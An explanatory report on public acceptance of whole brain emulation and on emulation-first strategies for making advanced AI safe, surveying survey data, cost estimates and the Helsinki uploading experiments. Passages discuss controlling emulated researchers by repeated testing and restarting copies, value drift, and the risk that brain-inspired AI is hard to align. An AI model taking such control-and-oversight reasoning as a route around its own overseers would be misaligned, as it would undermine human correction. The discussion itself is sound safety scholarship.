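# Public acceptance of brain emulation and the feasibility of emulation-first AI strategies

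## What brain emulation is, and four things acceptance can mean

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for modeling one particular brain on a computer in enough detail that the model behaves as that person would. People in the field also call the model an emulation. Mind uploading, the term most public surveys use, means making an emulation of a living or dead person, usually with the further idea that the person continues in it. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Some writers on AI risk nevertheless want emulated people to exist before other AI of comparable ability, or want to rely on emulated people to manage such AI. These emulation-first strategies need brains to scan and a society that allows the scanning, so their prospects depend partly on public acceptance.

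The technical definition is stricter than the popular one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) adopts a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original system from the same inputs, by any internal means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the system's internal chain of causes at some chosen level of biological detail. Nobody knows what level is needed. Copying the neurons and their connections may be enough, or a faithful model may also need particular proteins, hormones and non-neuronal brain cells.

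### From a brain to a running model

Making an emulation would take three steps: preserve and scan the brain, turn the scan into a working model, and run the model.

Present methods use destructive scanning, in which recording the brain's structure destroys the brain. After death, technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, remove the brain and cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick. They image each section under an electron microscope, which can show single synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. Software then traces each neuron from section to section, and human proofreaders correct its errors. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

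A brain could be preserved years before it is scanned. Brain preservation, or biostasis, means keeping a dead person's brain structure intact by cold or chemical fixation, in the hope of later revival or emulation. One form, cryonics, stores the brain or whole body at very low temperature after legal death, and some people have already signed up for it. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 people who work in the field. Respondents rated emulation as the method most likely to be the first to bring back someone preserved with today's techniques. They disagreed about whether emulation would count as revival, which is notable because, as McKenzie and colleagues concede, the group is probably more optimistic than other scientists.

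Most of these practitioners estimate that the chance of a cooled brain's wiring becoming untraceable reaches 50% somewhere between a few hours and a few days after the heart stops. Under what they call ideal conditions, a standby team starts work within about ten minutes of the heart stopping, so a person who wants a good scan has to arrange it in advance. Starting before legal death would preserve the brain better still, but McKenzie and colleagues know of no jurisdiction that permits it, so the best scan would require a change in the law.

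A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the strength or delay of each synapse or the electrical properties of each cell, which a working model also needs (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Researchers can measure some of these properties in a small living animal before they slice its brain. In people, electrodes reach a few thousand neurons at best, out of about 86 billion. Researchers building a human emulation would therefore have to infer how the neurons behave mostly from how they look, which Zanichelli and colleagues list among the field's unsolved problems.

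To run the model, the computer has to supply it with sights, sounds and bodily signals, and turn its output into speech or movement. The model also has to change its own connections as it runs, because otherwise it could not learn.

Fiction and philosophy often describe a different procedure, the gradual replacement of neurons in a living person, called a Moravec transfer after the roboticist Hans Moravec. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), a psychological study with 1,007 participants, used a story of this type. A researcher injects himself with tiny robots that travel to his brain and replace his nerve cells one at a time. The robots then copy the brain's functions to a computer and shut down. His body falls to the floor and he wakes up inside the computer. No such robots exist. In the story, a living man acts on himself and the result is immediate, whereas destructive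 scanning needs a corpse, a laboratory and possibly a long wait. Approving of the story therefore doesn't imply approving of slicing a brain to scan it.

### Chatbots and digital twins

An emulation is also easy to confuse with AI that already exists. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, learns statistical patterns from text by a very large number of people and contains no map of anyone's brain. A chatbot trained on one person's writings is more like an emulation, but it is still a simulation in the sense above. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could imitate the diarist's style and opinions well. If it were asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A true emulation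 would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

Commercial language blurs the difference. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), an article from *MIT Technology Review*, covers "mindclones", software avatars meant to be conscious, which the biotech executive Martine Rothblatt proposed in a 2014 book. The article lists their present status as "available in unconscious formats". Neuroscientists' term "digital twin" is also confusing. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a digital twin of the human brain, an AI model that it will train on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The main instrument is functional MRI, which tracks blood flow and averages over many neurons. Such a model might predict patterns of brain activity well, but it would not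 be a copy of any one participant's wiring.

### The state of the science in late 2026

As of December 2026, nobody has emulated a human or mouse brain, and the best-developed work on an animal with legs is on the fruit fly. Researchers published the wiring of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, in 2024. In September 2026 they added an adult male's brain and nerve cord, the first complete map of its kind for a male animal, according to *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, from the British research funder UKRI. By then the company Eon Systems had run a fly-brain model in a simulated body that walked and groomed itself, though Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that the model cannot form a memory. A newer model, reported from a November conference in Xu Yue's *Scientists Use a Brain Map to Predict a Virtual Fly's Movements* (2026),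 connects the fly's nerve cord to its 96 leg muscles and produces activity similar to that of live flies when they walk and turn. Work on mammals is far behind. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain in late 2025 was one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. The largest human piece was about the same size, and proofreaders had finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Supercomputers have run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but the builders estimated the wiring from scans too coarse to show a single cell. At current speeds, imaging an entire human brain within a decade would require some 30,000 electron microscopes.

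### Toleration, approval, willingness and uptake

Public acceptance of a technology can mean at least four things. Toleration means that people don't seek to forbid others from using it. Approval means that they judge its use morally acceptable, or good for society. Willingness means that they say they would use it themselves. Uptake means that they actually enroll, pay or consent.

Cosmetic surgery shows how one person can accept something in some of these senses but not others. A woman may think it absurd to ban eyelid surgery, so she tolerates it, but also think that the fashion for it does harm, so she does not approve. She tells a friend that she will probably have it done when she turns fifty, which is willingness, but at sixty she has never called a clinic. Her brother may think surgery is fine for anyone who wants it but shudder at the idea of having it himself. Both sets of views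 are consistent, so it would be a mistake to infer from his approval that he will book surgery, or from her disapproval that she would vote to ban it.

Research on uploading and preservation usually measures only one of the four. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* measured approval. Participants read a story about a researcher, then rated nine statements about him from 1 to 7, such as that he had acted in a morally correct way or that his decision was appalling. A high score means that the participant did not condemn him. The scores do not show whether participants would take the injection themselves, or whether those with low scores would want the police involved.

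Belief that a technology works is also separate from comfort with other people using it. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026) reports a survey of 334 US physicians. Only 27.9% found it somewhat or very plausible that preservation could enable revival, yet 49.1% were comfortable with patients choosing it. At least a fifth were therefore comfortable with patients choosing something they did not themselves call plausible. Comfort is close to toleration but more demanding, since a doctor can dislike a patient's decision and still not want it outlawed. Support for a ban could therefore be lower than the 30.0% who reported discomfort.

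### Why answers about an unseen technology are unstable

Most people asked about uploading have had little reason to think about it before. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, so hardly any respondent will know one. The public learns about it largely from films, novels and, lately, social media. After the male fly map came out in September 2026, X users posted clips of virtual fly brains playing the video games Beat Saber and Doom, and some launched related cryptocurrencies. One Reddit user worried that people were torturing the fly. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber clip's creator said that the system was overtrained on one song and failed on others.

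Realistic behavior is weak evidence that a brain has been emulated. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a nematode worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly body through a trained artificial neural network. The body walked very realistically, but they call the result biologically meaningless because the trained network could produce good walking from the wrong animal's nervous system. A survey respondent who has seen clips of simulations like this may believe that uploading has already begun, and may answer differently after a short conversation with a neuroscientist.

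It is hard to say whether better information would make people more or less accepting. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, doctors who knew more about preservation gave it somewhat higher odds of retaining the necessary information, but the rank correlation was modest (0.26, where 1 is a perfect match). The causation may also run the other way, since doctors who find the idea promising have more reason to read about it.

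Low awareness makes answers unusually sensitive to a question's wording, because respondents with no settled picture of the technology have to use the one in the questionnaire. The story of the self-replacing researcher removes several doubts in advance: the procedure works the first time, the man who wakes up is recognisably him, and no second copy is left behind. Its designers deliberately had the body die so that participants would not wonder about two copies of the same mind. That is sensible in an experiment on moral judgment, but the resulting score applies only to that version of uploading. Participants might rate a version with a microtome and a ten-year wait quite differently.

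Even among professionals, the apparent level of support depends heavily on which question is reported. In the physician survey, 70.7% supported prescribing anticoagulants to terminal patients to improve preservation. Support fell to 44.3% for beginning the procedure before the heart stops, in patients who combine preservation with medical assistance in dying. These questions differ in substance, so the gap does not measure a pure wording effect. Still, a newspaper could truthfully report from the same 334 people either that seven in ten doctors would help or that fewer than three in ten think the idea plausible.

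Saying yes to a hypothetical upload also requires no fee, operation or conversation with one's family. People commonly promise more in surveys than they deliver when they actually have to pay, a gap that economists call hypothetical bias. Even people who commit publicly may change their minds. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* describes a programmer with a degenerative muscle disease who publicly agreed, about ten years ago, to let the surgeon Sergio Canavero move his head to a donor's body. He later withdrew and got married.

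Hypothetical bias distorts figures on willingness the most, because actually uploading would require far more sacrifice than saying yes in a survey. Tolerating other people's choice to upload requires little sacrifice, so a person who says that others should be free to do it may well mean it. But nobody has yet campaigned for or against emulation on any scale, and respondents who have never heard the case for a ban cannot know whether they would remain tolerant after hearing it.

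## Proposals to develop emulation first, and how many people each needs

Some proposals to develop emulation before other advanced AI could work with ten uploaded volunteers, while others make sense only if most of the population uploads. Nearly all of them start from the argument that an emulated person would have human values from the start and could think fast enough to help make other AI safe.

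### The argument for going first

Anna Salamon gave an early version of the argument in a 2011 talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that is at least as capable as people in most or all kinds of thinking. Both then worked at an AI safety organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which later released the transcript (MIRI, 2014).

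Salamon began with the difficulty of giving AI acceptable goals. The range of possible goals is vast, and most of them would lead a very powerful AI to rearrange the world in ways that killed us. An emulation would start with the goals of the person whose brain it copies, so nobody would have to translate fairness or happiness into code. She called emulations "a relatively known quantity", which is a weaker claim than saying they are safe. She illustrated the downsides of human values with a picture of marching soldiers.

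The rest of the argument depends on emulations being software, which their operators could copy onto as many computers as they could afford and, with fast enough hardware, run faster than a biological brain. Salamon used the example of the atomic bomb, estimating that the United States had a four-year lead. If a project with that lead ran its emulations at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety before a rival caught up. Only their thinking would speed up; laboratory experiments would take as long as before. Computers would also seem slower to a fast emulation, but Salamon counts that as an advantage in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, because researchers with more time to think per unit of computing power would rely more on theory and less on brute force.

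Operators could also study an emulation before trusting it by starting the same copy many times under different conditions and watching what it did. Salamon compared this to the Panopticon, a prison designed for constant surveillance, and conceded that moral objections might rule it out. Her abstract also reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, where the vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. The participants were attending a conference on advanced AI, so the poll doesn't measure public opinion.

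Salamon did not expect a world of emulations to last, because emulated researchers could design AGI faster than biological ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a different lesson from this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) summarizes his argument that AI built from scratch will eventually outperform emulations, so humanity has to survive its arrival in any case. He concludes that developing emulation first would add another dangerous transition. Eth replies that the arrival of emulations would be fairly mild, because psychiatrists already know the signs of an antisocial mind, brains tolerate small errors, and one more mind of human ability among seven billion could not easily take over. Eth sees the later transition to AI built from scratch as the dangerous one, and argues that fast, carefully chosen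 emulated researchers would make it less dangerous.

An illustrative calculation shows what the two disagree about. Suppose that AI built without emulated help carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that the arrival of emulations carries a 5% risk. Developing emulation first is then safer only if emulated researchers cut the risk from AI to below about 16%. At that level, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes is 0.95 × 0.84, or about 80%, the same as without emulation. Nobody knows the true value of any of these three risks, but a modest reduction in the risk from AI would be enough to justify a small extra risk from emulations.

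Interest revived when AI began to advance quickly. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes ambitious technologies, has held workshops on the subject since 2023. *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (Foresight Institute, 2023) describes emulation as potentially "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024), the report on the following year's meeting, mentions entities that would be "aligned by default". Both descriptions are assumptions, because nobody has made such a mind yet. At the 2024 workshop, Maria Avramidou of Oxford agreed that a successful emulation should start with human values but warned that those values could drift. For example, if the environment rewards emulations that copy themselves, later generations will contain more emulations that want to do so.

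Some writers argue for developing emulation first by describing a society in which "digital people" live and work alongside everyone else. A digital person could check an AI's decisions far faster and more cheaply than a biological supervisor could. Employers who could hire digital people would have less reason to build riskier AI, and a society with digital criminals would already have learned to police its large computers. The writers admit that such a society might also grow so fast that it built dangerous AI sooner.

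### A price for the researchers' plan

The most concrete plan comes from David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, who presented it at the 2023 workshop. He proposed running safety researchers faster as uploads, whereas most people who want AI to go well try either to slow it down or to make safety research more productive. He thought the first human uploads might exist before 2040 with unlimited funding. He discussed the details with Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023).

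The plan would use expansion microscopy, in which technicians soak brain tissue in a gel and swell it until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its fine structure. Fluorescent tags would mark the proteins in each neuron's membrane, which govern how the cell responds to signals. The dialogue works out the cost:

- The brain and spinal cord occupy about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Swelling them elevenfold in each dimension gives about 1.9 cubic metres.
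- One microscope covers about 10,000 cubic micrometres a second, so the job takes about 190 trillion microscope-seconds.
- Finishing in ten years therefore takes about 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they cost $120 billion.

X-ray machines at particle accelerators might do the imaging for about $3 billion, but they can distinguish very few tags, so they would suffice only if researchers could infer the membrane proteins from the shapes of the cells. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, by MxSchons, the company that coordinated the State of Brain Emulation Report, also uses a budget of $100 billion for a human connectome, or a little over a dollar for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

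Public opinion matters more than the small number of volunteers suggests, because the work would cost so much. A rich enthusiast could pay to preserve ten brains, but a programme costing $120 billion for microscopes alone would probably need government funding, so taxpayers would have to support it, not just tolerate it. The dialogue imagines an international consortium with 10 to 100 sites and around 100,000 technicians.

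### Hanson's economy of copies

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson also arrives at a small number of originals, but by forecasting what competition would produce once emulations, or "ems", became cheap. He does not offer the forecast as a plan for making AI safe. In his scenario, most ems work most of the time for wages near subsistence, which for an em is little more than the cost of running it. Many are temporary copies, made for one short task and then deleted.

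The reasoning is ordinary supply and demand. Suppose one excellent software engineer agrees to upload and lets an employer copy her. The employer can then fill every similar post with copies of her, and a rival firm that hires anyone slower or more expensive will lose business. Each new copy costs only the hardware it runs on, so the supply of copies grows until wages fall to about that cost. Other engineers can't raise wages or protect their own jobs by refusing to upload. Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that most ems would descend from the few hundred humans who were most productive in the new economy. Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, gives an upper figure of about a thousand originals, with billions or even trillions of copies in each clan.

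Three hundred people are about one in 27 million of the world's population, so even if nearly everyone finds uploading repellent, some three hundred capable people almost certainly will not. Personal distaste therefore can't stop Hanson's scenario, but a law against copying could, at least where it applied. Competition would put pressure on such a law, because a country that banned ems would have to trade with countries that used them.

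It is less clear who the few hundred would be. According to a critique of Hanson's book in Econlib (2016), employers free to copy anyone would favour humble workaholics who had little personal life and served without complaint. Such a workforce would be quite different from the lively human society Hanson describes. The choice of people also matters for safety. Eth expects the public to want unusually ethical people uploaded first, but concedes that market forces could override that preference once companies choose whom to upload. He also notes that Hanson's ems would probably be more careful and law-abiding than most people today, but that fierce competition might still lead their employers to neglect AI safety.

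### How many people must be willing

The number of people who have to upload depends on what the emulations are for.

| Purpose of the emulations | People who must upload | What everyone else must do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research by copies of a few experts | A handful | Permit scanning, copying and fast running, and probably help to pay |
| An emulated workforce, or a group meant to represent humanity | Hundreds or thousands | Permit all of this on a large scale, and live with the competition |
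| Letting ordinary people keep pace with AI | Most of the population | Very few could stay out |

Salamon and Shulman's plan and davidad's plan each need a handful of people. Hanson's economy needs a few hundred. Eth gives no figure, but he would like to draw emulations from diverse cultures so that their joint decisions approach what humanity would want on reflection. Ten people could hardly represent the world, so his proposal could also need a few hundred.

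This literature mostly treats mass uploading as a distant prospect. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, imagine uploading first as a safety measure, then as a luxury for the wealthy, and finally as a necessity for the masses if the planet becomes unlivable. At the 2024 Foresight workshop, Jan Kirchner, then at OpenAI, said that uploading or brain interfaces might help people keep up with increasingly complex AI, but cautioned that even people connected directly to AI could be at risk. A strategy that depends on mass uploading would fail if most people declined to be uploaded, even if they tolerated others doing so.

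The following figures, which are purely illustrative, show why the smaller plans don't depend on mass willingness. Suppose that 10 volunteers upload, that the operators run 10,000 copies of each, and that every copy runs at 100 times human speed:

10 volunteers × 10,000 copies = 100,000 emulations

100,000 emulations × 100 subjective years per calendar year = 10 million person-years of work a year

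The operators would double the amount of output by buying more computers. Adding ten more volunteers would not increase it, and 100,000 copies of one volunteer would produce as much as the same number of copies made from ten. Running 100,000 emulations at 100 times human speed would take a great deal of computing power, roughly as much as running ten million at normal speed.

Ten million person-years of work by copies of ten people would probably be worth less than the same amount of work by ten million different people. Copies of one researcher share her education and blind spots, so 10,000 of them would be bad at catching one another's mistakes. This is a reason to recruit fifty or five hundred volunteers instead of ten, but not to persuade the general public to upload.

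Copying does not reduce the need for other people to tolerate the project. A single legislature could stop it by banning the scan, the copying or the use of emulated labour, however keen the ten volunteers were. In a democracy, toleration by a bare majority might not be enough if the minority cared much more about the issue. The small plans therefore need about one person in a billion to be willing and perhaps half of everyone else to tolerate the project.

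The count of ten also leaves out the people whose brains researchers would use while developing the method. Davidad's plan would start with organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue grown from cells, and work up through larger test systems and smaller brains. The first attempt to emulate a human brain would probably fail, and Foresight Institute lists failed uploads among its ethical concerns. Early donors would need to accept a high chance that their brains would help improve the method but not be successfully emulated.

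### Who should go first

Every copy starts out with the original's character, so choosing the originals matters more than choosing staff for an ordinary project. Feygin and colleagues give the most detailed procedure, drawing on the selection of the first American astronauts and the Human Genome Project's rules for DNA donors. Candidates would be volunteers aged 21 to 65. The organisers would exclude anyone with a significant brain injury, a conviction for violent crime or one of several psychiatric diagnoses, including schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. They would favour people who care about others' welfare and have little interest in power.

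The search would begin with advertisements around the world. Candidates would then take a series of personality tests, made long and tedious to discourage half-hearted applicants. Finally, a small group would live with one another and the research team for as long as the budget allowed. This would let observers see how the candidates really behaved and give the candidates time to withdraw. Feygin and colleagues would prefer to upload several AI safety researchers at once, in case one emulation went wrong.

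They would also bar the project's own staff and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer. This is sensible, but it excludes some of the people most likely to understand the work. The volunteers will not be a random sample, since experiments have found that approval of uploading varies with personality.

A more serious difficulty is that Feygin and colleagues plan for donors to survive the scan. They would select people in their mental prime and promise them lifelong support. Destructive scanning would kill a healthy forty-year-old researcher who volunteered. Otherwise, developers would have to wait for suitable people to die near a preservation team, of something that spares the brain, before old age has impaired their thinking. Very few AI safety researchers will meet all of those conditions in any given decade. Developers in a hurry would therefore look to volunteers with terminal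 illnesses, and would want to start the procedure before the heart stopped. So a plan that needs only ten people may still need the public to accept a new form of assisted death.

### Whether consent covers the copies

Suppose one of the ten volunteers signs a contract to do safety research after uploading. Feygin and colleagues ask whether the emulation would be legally bound by a contract it did not sign, and whether the operators could ethically terminate the emulation if it stopped seeing the value of the work.

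One argument for holding the emulation to the agreement is that, when it wakes, it remembers signing and has the same reasons for doing so. People also keep promises they made when they were younger, though they may have changed far more since then. But a person who takes a job can normally resign, and a copy that has worked for some time is no longer in exactly the same position as the person who signed. If 1% of the 100,000 copies in the example changed their minds, 1,000 emulations would ask to leave.

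The agreement is even stranger if emulations run at 100 times human speed, because each would experience a century in one calendar year on the project. No volunteer can know what she will want after a hundred years of research, let alone agree on behalf of 10,000 successors who will each have a different century of experience.

Salamon observed that a digital worker could save a copy of itself at a moment of peak productivity and restart from it whenever its mood changed. She joked that Big Brother could use the same trick to keep people's goals in place. If an operator restarted every copy that began to doubt the project, no copy would resign, and the operator would also erase the evidence of whether the original consent still held.

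At the 2023 Foresight workshop, the philosopher Robert Long presented emulations as an easy case for AI welfare. He suggested that they resemble us so closely that we can regard them as conscious and owe them moral consideration. Supporters of emulation first can't easily reject this, because they rely on the same resemblance to argue that an emulation's values would be trustworthy. It also gives people reason to object when somebody copies an emulation 10,000 times and deletes the copies. The public might therefore accept brain scanning but not the conditions under which emulations work.

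Consent also matters for people who never volunteered, because a volunteer's memories include things her husband told her in confidence and moments that embarrassed her friends. Feygin and colleagues would extend both informed consent and aftercare to close relations.

### The neuromorphic objection

Neuromorphic AI uses principles copied from the brain without reproducing any particular person. According to Eth, Bostrom considers it the most dangerous of the main routes to AGI. It would be messier than AI built from scratch, so engineers would struggle to give it the goals they chose, and it would lack the compassion an emulation inherits from the person it copies. Eth draws expected safety as a J-shaped curve that falls as an AI's design becomes more brain-like, then rises steeply as the design approaches an exact copy of a person's brain.

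Salamon listed three inputs to emulation (hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience) and noted that all three would also speed up brain-like AI. Critics add that partial results are bound to come first. Long before anyone can emulate a whole brain, researchers will have an accurate model of a patch of cortex or of the rules by which neurons learn, and an AI company could build those into its own systems without waiting for the rest. On this view, emulation research does harm until it succeeds completely, and most programmes would stop short of that.

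Eth replies that some tools favour emulation more than others. Neuromorphic AI needs a conceptual understanding of how the brain works, while emulation needs a great deal of detail. He would therefore fund tiny probes that record activity inside living neurons, which he thinks are nearly essential for emulation. But he expects the probes to advance neuroscience in general, so they would speed up both neuromorphic AI and emulation. Secrecy is another possible answer. Thiergart stressed the confidentiality of technical insights at the 2023 workshop. But secrets would be difficult to keep in a programme with 100,000 technicians on several continents.

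A third reply, from the dialogue on davidad's plan, is that short AI timelines may have made the objection moot. If powerful AI is coming soon from methods that draw little on neuroscience, insights from studying the brain can't bring it forward by much. This is reasonable, but accepting it means accepting most of the case that emulation will arrive too late.

A related problem affects what Rao calls low-fidelity approaches, which use partial data and machine learning to fill the gaps. Their supporters consider them faster and less expensive than high-fidelity emulation. In the dialogue, Thiergart worried that an AI trained to predict neural activity might resemble a person in familiar situations but behave unpredictably in new ones. Sandberg asked whether such systems would be human-like or merely "humanish", and expected experiments to settle the question. Until they do, there is less reason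 to trust the values of a low-fidelity emulation than those of a high-fidelity one.

### AI is already far ahead

Foresight Institute made its strategy conditional on AGI not being extremely close, on a concerted effort being able to greatly accelerate emulation, and on that acceleration not creating other serious risks. Some participants already doubted the first condition. Thiergart said she had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five, which pointed to about 2028. Davidad hoped for uploads before 2040. By December 2026, nobody had emulated a mouse brain, while AI systems were doing a good deal of skilled professional work.

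Supporters reply that AI will speed up emulation too. Software already traces neurons through brain images, and the dialogue predicts that AI will next help model their activity and then help design better microscopes. It ranks manufacturing and repairing the huge number of instruments as the hardest part to automate, requiring something close to a superintelligence. If a superintelligent AI builds the emulations, they will come too late to help make it safe. Robert McIntyre of the brain preservation company Nectome was more optimistic in 2023, when he discussed scanning a brain for under $100 million and uploading a human within five years, more than three of which have now passed.

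Arriving first might not be enough either. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats when emulation could arrive and whether it would then make a difference as separate questions. If the first emulations appeared six months before superintelligence and ran at 100 times human speed, they would have the equivalent of 50 years to think. If early hardware ran them at a tenth of human speed, they would have about 18 days.

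AI's lead also weakens the commercial case for emulation. At the 2023 workshop, the researcher Jacob Cannell argued that emulation can compete as a source of labour only if it costs no more than AGI. Eth points out that Hanson's scenario assumes emulation arrives long before AI could otherwise do the same jobs. An employer who can already rent a capable AI has little reason to pay for slicing and scanning an engineer's brain. The money would then have to come from people who want emulation for safety or survival.

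Developing emulation first in the strict sense, with emulated people in place before AI of comparable ability, therefore now requires somebody to hold AI back for years, perhaps decades. Its supporters need the public to back both restrictions on AI and permission for emulation, and support for the first doesn't guarantee support for the second. A voter who wants to stop companies from building minds that outthink her may see little difference between such a mind and 100,000 fast copies of a stranger. A law that limited large-scale computing or banned superhuman machine intelligence would probably cover emulations too, unless legislators exempted them. Strict limits could also take away the AI tools that emulation researchers rely on to trace neurons and build their models.

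## Experiments on how people judge a man who uploads himself

Most of the experimental evidence on approval of uploading comes from one research group at the University of Helsinki, led by the cognitive scientist Michael Laakasuo. Its three papers all use the story about a researcher who replaces his own brain cells. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reported four studies with 952 participants. *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) added a survey of 1,007 people. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) analysed further answers from the same 1,007 people, so its findings are not independent of the 2021 results. The group tested 1,959 people in all.

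### The story and the score

The man in the story is Henry Willington, a 42-year-old neuroscientist who has left his university. In 2050, he carries out the transfer alone in his office. The machines that replace his brain cells only pass signals back and forth, and the computer does the cells' work. Henry's body collapses and he wakes up in the computer only after it has run its final checks and disconnected the machines.

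In the full text of the story, which Laakasuo and colleagues printed in 2021, Henry has no permit for human experimentation. Getting one would take a long time, and he is confident that his technique is safe, so he goes ahead without it. This complicates every result, because a participant who thinks that scientists should follow the rules could rate him lower for skipping the permit and have no objection to uploading. The 2018 version probably had the same detail, since the later papers took the story from it. None of the studies compared Henry with a man who had a permit.

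The score, from 1 to 7, is the average of the answers to nine items (ten in the first study). Most concern approval. Two are closer to toleration, since they concern whether Henry should be punished and whether the law should allow what he did. Another, on how appealing his decision was, is closer to willingness. But the papers report only the combined score.

### Four studies in 2018

The first of the four studies, a pilot, recruited American workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For the next two, the researchers set up a temporary laboratory in a large public library in Espoo, near Helsinki, and recruited visitors who approached a desk with a sign inviting them to take part in psychological research. For the last, they emailed an online survey to Finnish student associations.

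| Participants | Number | What differed between versions of the story | Variance explained by the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US online workers | 268 | Nothing | 20% |
| Finnish library visitors | 160 | Where Henry's mind went | 31% |
| Finnish library visitors | 221 | Whether his heart stopped, and whether the story described his feelings afterwards | 32% |
| Finnish students | 303 | Nothing | 9% |

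Two traits predicted the score in all four samples. People with stronger purity concerns approved less, and people keener on science fiction approved more. Purity here means a concern with sanctity and degradation, which the Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures with items such as whether someone "violated standards of purity and decency" and whether chastity is an important virtue.

The researchers estimated these links by regression, a method that relates a score to several traits at once. In the final model for the 221 library visitors, each extra point on the seven-point purity scale went with 0.27 points less approval, holding the other traits constant. The model therefore predicts that a visitor who scores 6 on purity will approve about 1.1 points less, on a seven-point scale, than one who scores 2 (95% confidence interval about 0.4 to 1.7). Among the students, the same difference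 in purity goes with only about 0.6 points less approval. For science fiction, a four-point difference among the library visitors goes with about 1.2 points more approval.

A gap of one point is large enough to matter, but these traits leave most of the disagreement unexplained. The variance explained is the share of the spread in people's scores that the model accounts for. At 32%, knowing a visitor's traits makes the typical error in guessing her score about 18% smaller than guessing the overall average would. At the students' 9%, the error is only about 5% smaller, so knowing how much science fiction a student read and how she felt about chastity would be little help in predicting what she thought of Henry. The paper prints identical statistics for two different student models, so the 9% may be slightly off.

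Older people approved less in the American sample and in both library samples, by about 0.02 points per year of age, or roughly a point between a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old, before adjusting for other traits. Religious Americans also approved less. Among the first library visitors, the link with religiosity disappeared once the model included moral concerns such as purity and respect for authority, and a separate US survey found that religiosity did not predict support for uploading. In Finland, men approved more than women, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for science fiction. Neuroscience News' *Sci-Fi Fans Enthusiastic For Digitizing the Brain* quotes Laakasuo as saying that this sex difference appeared in the American data, but the published analysis found none there.

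Laakasuo and colleagues began without specific hypotheses about most of these traits. They acknowledge that testing 12 variables in one analysis gives about a 46% chance that at least one will look significant by luck. That is a good reason to trust only results that recur across studies, but they applied this rule a little unevenly. People who cared more about preventing harm disapproved more in both library studies, by almost the same amount (0.24 and 0.25 points for each point on the scale). The researchers call this a probable false positive because it was absent among the Americans and the students. It may be one, but two matching results from the same library could also reflect something real about its visitors. Knowing which would be useful because safety evidence might ease a worry about harm but probably not one about purity.

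### Changing the destination and the death

The first library experiment is the only one that varied what Henry became. Each visitor got a randomly chosen version in which his mind went into a computer, an android body, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. The researchers had expected more tolerance for the android and the chimpanzee, since people tend to accept what resembles them. They found no significant difference and concluded that people object to the transfer itself rather than its destination.

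The data are too limited to support that conclusion. Each version had about 40 readers. If their scores varied as much as those in the 2021 sample, an experiment of this size could easily miss a half-point difference between two destinations. The experiment also had no comparison story without a transfer, such as one in which Henry tests a risky drug on himself without a permit, so it can't show that people object to the transfer itself.

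In the second library experiment, Henry swallowed a capsule instead of using a needle, in case the injection had put people off. In one version his brain activity stopped but his heart kept beating, and in another both stopped. Half of the visitors also read how he felt after the transfer, to make it obvious that he was still alive. Neither stopping his heart nor describing his feelings had a significant effect on approval. With about 110 people in each group compared, the experiment would probably have detected a half-point difference, so its null result is more convincing than the one about destinations.

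These results don't show that people are indifferent to death in uploading, because no participant read a version in which the upload killed Henry and then failed. In both versions, his brain stopped and he woke up in the computer a moment later.

### Disgust

The researchers suspected that disgust explained the purity result, so they gave the second group of library visitors a questionnaire with three kinds of disgusting situation. Sexual disgust (hearing two strangers having sex) predicted lower approval, by 0.20 points for each extra point of disgust, while moral disgust (a student cheating for good grades) and pathogen disgust (stepping on dog poop) did not predict approval. Sexual disgust also predicted disapproval among the students. In the 2021 sample, it had a moderate correlation with approval of −0.32 (on a scale from −1 to 1), stronger than that of any other trait in the study.

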